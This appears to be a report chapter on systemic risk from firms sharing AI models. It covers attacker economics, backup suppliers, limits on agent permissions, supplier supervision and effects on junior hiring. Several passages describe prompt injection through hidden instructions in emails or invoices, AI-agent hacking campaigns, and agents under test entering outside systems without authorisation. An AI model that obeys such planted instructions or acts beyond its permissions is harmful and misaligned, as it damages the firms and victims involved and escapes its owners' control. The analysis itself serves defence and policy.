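Accidents happen at random, but attackers choose their target and timing. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more firms adopt it, if the attack's cost stays the same. Suppose an attacker spends $1 million finding a reliable way to manipulate a model and can then steal $5,000 from each firm that uses it. The attack breaks even at 200 firms and makes a profit beyond that. However, popular suppliers can afford better security, which raises the attacker's costs, so the danger doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of customers.

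An attacker can manipulate an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. The agent may treat them as if they came from its owner and use its own permissions to carry them out. A trick that works on an insurer's claims agent might also work on a freight broker's booking agent built on the same model. It could fail if the broker filters incoming text differently or gives its agent fewer permissions. A flaw in a shared tool, such as a connector that thousands of agents use to access email, would give attackers a similar way in.

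Attackers can also use their own agents to target organisations that have nothing in common. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

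In October 2026, Reuters reported a much larger campaign, in which one person's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies (carried by NDTV as *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*). The victims included makers of farm equipment, home appliances and engines. A security researcher who observed the campaign estimated that it cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful breach. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took, and at least one breached site held only product support information, so the number of companies is a better measure of the campaign's reach than of the damage.

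At about $4 per attempt, an attacker hardly needs to choose between industries. This is perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI ability affecting many industries at once, and it happened on real websites, unlike the simulated attacks in AISI's tests. It is also very different from the spillover Mako had in mind, because a company can be a victim without using AI. Some intrusions involve no attacker. The New Indian Express describes several cases in 2026 in which agents under test entered outside systems without authorisation.

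### What a second supplier is worth

After the September outages, an analyst quoted by ITPro advised companies to use several models and to prepare other ways of working. How much a second supplier helps depends on ρ. If each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time, the chance that both are unavailable at the same moment is

0.01² + ρ × 0.01 × 0.99.

With independent suppliers, this comes to 0.01%, or less than an hour a year. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 0.31%, or 27 hours. That is still far below the 88 hours a firm would lose with one supplier, but the backup helps much less than it would if the suppliers failed independently. Switching also takes preparation, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. If thousands of firms switch to the same backup at once, they may overload it.

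Some firms will want a second model to check the first one's work. Kim and colleagues tested this by having one model grade the others' answers. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The bias was often worse when both models came from the same company. In the delegation formula, a related checker catches a smaller share of failures (*d*) than you would expect from its own exam score. Ordinary software used as a checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

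People are the most independent backup, but a firm has to keep enough of them. Suppose agents handle 10,000 invoices a day and the remaining staff can handle 500. A two-day outage leaves 19,000 invoices unprocessed. The staff can prevent the worst consequences if they know which invoices are urgent and still have the access and practice to process them. During the CrowdStrike failure, some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, which kept a few flights moving but could not replace the normal system.

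### Limits on what agents may do

Backups keep work going during an outage but help little if an agent does something harmful. Limiting the agent's permissions helps more, whether the cause is an accident or an attack. An agent that drafts emails doesn't need permission to send them, and one that analyses accounts doesn't need permission to make transfers. Without those permissions, an agent can do less harm if it malfunctions or follows a hidden instruction.

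If a person has to approve every large payment, the agent isn't running the payment process on its own, and the firm has to pay for the approvals. Nagaraj and Lee's argument about irreversible harm therefore conflicts directly with the boldest version of Mako's forecast. Firms have the most reason to keep agents out of the steps where a shared fault would do the most damage.

A single firm may still set its limits too loosely, since it doesn't bear the losses of its partners and competitors if a fault spreads to them. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that firms acting separately will spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall is largest for the firms with the most connections. This is a standard economic argument for regulation.

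### Watching the suppliers

Regulators can supervise the suppliers as well as the firms that use them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial supervisors oversee the technology companies that banks and insurers depend on most. In November 2025 they named the first of these companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Such supervisors could ask a model developer how it tests updates, where its computers are and how quickly it can restore an older version.

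But financial supervisors oversee only finance. If a faulty model also stopped warehouses and laboratories, no authority would necessarily have known in advance that all three relied on it. The firms might not have known either. A bank may buy fraud checks from one company and a customer service agent from another without realising that both use the same model. Reed and colleagues observe that suppliers tend not to share what they know about risks, most likely for commercial reasons.

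A shared register of what AI agents depend on would be a sensible first step. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that an organisation record the model, tools and login credentials each of its agents uses, as well as what the agent can do. Using two otherwise identical agents together is safer if they run on different models. If firms reported this information to a common authority, it could estimate how many agents would stop working if a particular model failed. The authority would have to protect the register, because it would be valuable to an attacker.

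### Shared models also share repairs

Depending on a few suppliers has an advantage, because one repair can reach every customer. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model, and the supplier fixes a flaw in it one day after the flaw is found. The firms' exposure adds up to 1,000 days. If each firm instead had its own system with its own flaw and took 60 days to fix it, the total would be 60,000 days. In this invented example, sharing a model cuts total exposure by a factor of 60, although all the firms are vulnerable on the same day.

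A large supplier can also notice attacks that no single victim would recognise. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign from suspicious use of its product and warned the affected organisations, which were in unrelated industries. A small firm with its own model would not see activity across industries like this, and would not have the staff to act on it.

Sharing may therefore lower the average loss but increase the loss on the worst day. For a shop that can survive a bad day, sharing could be a very good choice. It is much less attractive for hospitals or payment systems, where many people depend on at least some of the providers still working. The choice also depends on whether the supplier or an attacker finds the flaw, since an agent that can move money could do a lot of damage in a day.

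CrowdStrike's faulty update was a rapid repair of this kind, meant to help its program recognise a new method of attack. It went out through a channel designed to protect every customer within minutes, so the crash spread just as quickly. Releasing the update to 1% of customers first would have limited the damage, but when attackers are already using a flaw, a staged release leaves the other 99% exposed for longer. A supplier could reasonably release changes in a model's behaviour slowly and security fixes fast, but that policy would not have stopped the CrowdStrike update, which crashed 8.5 million computers, because it would have been treated as a security fix.

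## What happens to jobs when several industries automate together

A bank and a wholesaler that use similar agents may stop hiring for similar clerical jobs at the same time. That would weaken the usual reassurance that people who lose work to automation in one industry find it in another.

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes how demand for workers usually adjusts to automation. When a machine takes over a task, a firm needs fewer people to produce the same output, which they call the displacement effect. Production also gets cheaper, so the firm can sell more and its customers have money left to spend elsewhere. Both create demand for workers in tasks that machines haven't taken over. New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage, which they call the reinstatement effect. They estimate that the two effects roughly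 balanced in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but that displacement has been stronger since the late 1980s.

Online freelance work is a small example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research that found demand for skills such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Probably few translators could do that programming work.

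Suppose a freight company replaces its bookkeepers with AI agents. When only one industry automates, the bookkeepers might move to a bank or a software company. But if those employers are buying the same agents, their openings disappear at the same time. New kinds of office work also help displaced workers less, because an agent that can already do many kinds may be able to do the new ones from the first day.

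### Losing a job and finding one

If a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share *h* of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles where the two flows are equal. With *u* as the unemployment rate, s(1 − u) = hu, so

u = s/(s + h).

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not forecasts. The average search lasts 1/*h* months.

| | Monthly job-loss rate (*s*) | Monthly job-finding rate (*h*) | Unemployment | Average search |
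|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5% | 30% | 4.8% | 3.3 months |
| More job losses | 2% | 30% | 6.3% | 3.3 months |
| Slower hiring | 1.5% | 20% | 7.0% | 5 months |
| Both | 2% | 20% | 9.1% | 5 months |
| Fewer job losses, slower hiring | 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 5 months |

Layoffs at the freight company raise *s*, but *h* depends on the other employers that might have hired the bookkeepers. In this example, slower hiring raises unemployment more than the extra job losses do.

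In the last row, unemployment is the same as at the start, but finding a job takes 50% longer. Workers are less likely to lose their jobs, while people without jobs are worse off, so a steady unemployment rate can hide a real fall in hiring. Graduates looking for their first job fare worst because they have no job to benefit from the added security. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* describes something similar in the United States, citing a low hiring rate as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

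### What payroll records show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, which together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The widely quoted 19% is this gap between the groups, not a fall in employment. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied grew by about 6%.

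The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, by at least as much as in other occupations. In the formula, this looks like a fall in *h* without a rise in *s*.

Employment of young people fell most in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on the use of its models, people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. There was no similar pattern in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence that AI is involved.

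Education is the biggest weakness in that case. Young people's employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work too reduces it to 8, which is not statistically significant. Education may be a separate cause, or it may be part of how AI has its effect, since models are good at the kind of knowledge people get from textbooks. The researchers don't claim to have measured a causal effect. The gap is also larger in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys.

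*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses official US records that link employers to employees. Employment of early-career workers in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The fall in hiring began immediately, which somewhat weakens the case that AI caused it, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months.

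### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that earlier studies may have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) explains that new workers need more supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues, so they are harder to employ when everyone is at home.

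Lambert and Schindler compared how junior hiring changed in occupations, regions and firms more and less exposed to AI, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring weakened when they also accounted for remote work.

A simple formula shows how the two causes could get mixed up. If a study considers only AI exposure, it will report an effect of

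a + b·δ,

where *a* is AI's true effect, *b* is the effect of remote work, and δ is how much remote work increases with AI exposure. If AI does nothing, remote work cuts junior hiring by 20%, and δ is 0.8, the study will report that AI cut hiring by 16%.

Measuring both causes separates their effects only if enough occupations have one without the other. If the correlation between the two measures is *r*, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times as large as it would be with no correlation, or about 2.8 times at *r* = 0.8. Modest differences in the data can then change which cause appears responsible.

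The timing favours remote work over AI as the explanation for the early fall in junior hiring. The junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries when ChatGPT came out, according to the blog forklightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. The New York Fed found that AI didn't explain rising unemployment among young graduates but that remote work seemed to matter, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, as reported in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

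Later developments are harder to explain by remote work, because the gap in the payroll data kept widening until June 2026, long after the pandemic had sent people home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point difference fell only to 15. Brynjolfsson's team also counted people in jobs, while Lambert and Schindler counted hires and job advertisements. Remote work may have started the decline and AI may have prolonged it, but neither study can establish that.

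### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and focused on 2026 because firms might not have used AI widely enough to affect graduates before then. Unemployment among recent graduates also didn't rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

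This doesn't contradict the payroll study. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed in the household survey but is missing from the software jobs in ADP's records. The survey also covers far fewer people, so it could miss a moderate rise.

Young people without degrees may be a poor comparison group as well. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that exposed occupations came to have fewer workers under 30 and fewer workers without degrees, but more graduates. If AI harms young non-graduates too, comparing graduates with them will hide part of the effect. The same problem affects a second post in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* series, which takes rising unemployment in both groups as a sign that AI is not the main cause. Fairlie and Wu avoid this problem by comparing young graduates with older ones.

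### What employers plan

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes computing, media and services such as tax advice. Most firms expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level staff, 31% expected AI to reduce hiring and 5.5% expected an increase. For experienced staff, 25% expected a reduction and 10% an increase.

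Workers may struggle to move between the two sectors, because firms in both expected to hire fewer people, including experienced ones. But the survey counts firms rather than jobs, so heavy hiring at a few firms could offset small cuts at many others. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling, 42% predicted less entry-level hiring because of AI, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Some managers may therefore be blaming AI for cuts that weak sales would have forced anyway.

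Hiring plans can also change quickly. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a survey in which US employers planned in the autumn to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring planned to hire 5.6% more.

### Three views of what comes next

Many economists expect slow and uneven adoption that leaves people time to adjust. A 2025 study by the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the mix of US occupations was not changing unusually fast. Jacobs reports this finding in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US*, along with a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of US workers, probably with only a temporary effect on employment. The rise in unemployment depends heavily on how quickly workers are displaced. If 6.5% of workers lost their jobs evenly over ten years, the unemployment rate in the example above would rise from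 4.8% to only 4.9%. Over two years, it would rise to 5.6%, or to 8.1% if the job-finding rate also fell to 20%.

Others think automation could eliminate tasks faster than new ones are created. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines do steadily more complex ones. Wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks left for people. If human work can only get so complex, wages eventually collapse, and this can begin before machines have taken the last task. In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that US unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. If 2% of workers lost their jobs each month, the share of unemployed people finding work each month would have to fall to 18% for unemployment to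 reach 10%, or to 8% for it to reach 20%. At 8%, the average search would last more than a year.

A third view is that people who lose their jobs to AI agents will move into physical work and work that requires a person to be accountable. As automation makes some things cheaper, customers can spend more on care, repairs and building. The argument is stronger for physical work, at least until robots improve. Legally requiring a responsible person may protect very few jobs, because one accountant might sign off the work of fifty agents. People who move from an office to a warehouse may also earn less, even if unemployment stays low.

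The table applies these views to the four domains.

| | Slow adoption | Automation outruns new tasks | Physical and accountable work absorbs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Fewer junior posts, but most programmers stay | Agents also do most of the new tasks | Fewer programmers, with some people responsible for releases and security |
| Scientific research | Agents assist, and scientists choose the questions | Computational research goes first, laboratory work later | More technicians to test agents' ideas |
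| Supply chains | Little change for years | Planners lose work first, drivers later | More jobs in warehouses, transport and repair |
| Financial operations | Firms don't replace clerks who retire | Clerical work and most approvals disappear | Fewer clerks, but people still approve payments and sign accounts |

If adoption is slow, hiring should weaken at different times in different domains. If automation takes over tasks faster than new ones appear, hiring should fall in all four domains within a few years. The third view predicts that warehouses and laboratories will hire more people while banks and software companies hire fewer. So far, stable total employment and a growing gap for young workers fit slow adoption best, but they could also be early signs of either of the other two outcomes.

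### Who learns to check the work

The first and third views depend on people who can check what agents produce. Many of them learned by doing the simple work themselves. A junior accountant who has matched hundreds of payments by hand is more likely to notice when an agent has credited the wrong customer. But *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) points out that many entry-level finance jobs consist of the information processing that language models speed up.

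In a survey experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and randomly described the work as either standardised or requiring judgement. On a scale from 1 to 5, managers' likelihood of using AI instead of hiring a junior averaged 3.2 for standardised work and about half a point less for work requiring judgement. The importance they gave to human review averaged at least 4.3 for both. Managers therefore want people to review AI's work, but are more willing to give AI the standardised tasks on which future reviewers would have practised.

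When firms stop hiring juniors, the resulting shortage of experienced staff takes years to appear. Suppose a firm has 100 experienced reviewers, 5% leave each year, and a junior needs five years to become one. If the firm stops hiring juniors today, those already in training can replace the people who leave for the next five years. The number of reviewers then falls to 77 by year ten and 60 by year fifteen. A junior hired at that point would still need five years to become a reviewer. One firm can hire reviewers from its competitors, but that fails if they all stopped training people at the same time. The risk of losing trained staff to a competitor also gives each firm a reason to let others do the training.

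A firm may keep delegating work to an agent even if its reviewers catch fewer of the agent's failures. In the earlier example of a code change, reviewers caught 90% of failures, and delegation cost $182 instead of $400. If less experienced reviewers caught only 70%, delegation would cost $246, which is still much cheaper, but the share of changes with an uncaught fault would triple from 2% to 6%.

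AI may also help juniors to learn. In a large study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, an AI assistant that suggested replies helped novices far more than experienced workers. During outages of the assistant, workers were still faster than they had been before using it, which suggests that they had learned from it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found less encouraging results among doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before the centres adopted AI, although differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. People in both studies still did the task themselves, whereas they get no practice when an agent does all of it.

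If remote work is the main reason for weak junior hiring, firms can address it fairly easily. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* suggests organising hybrid work around training and mentoring. That would not be enough if AI agents have also taken over the tasks that junior staff learn from.

When agents fail, a firm can't rely on temporary staff to take over, because a fault in a shared model could leave its competitors calling the same staffing agencies at the same time. The firm could keep its own employees in practice by having them do some of the work by hand. Doing 5% of the code changes this way would add about $11, or 6%, to the average cost of a change. The firm would pay that every month but see most of the benefit only when an agent failed.
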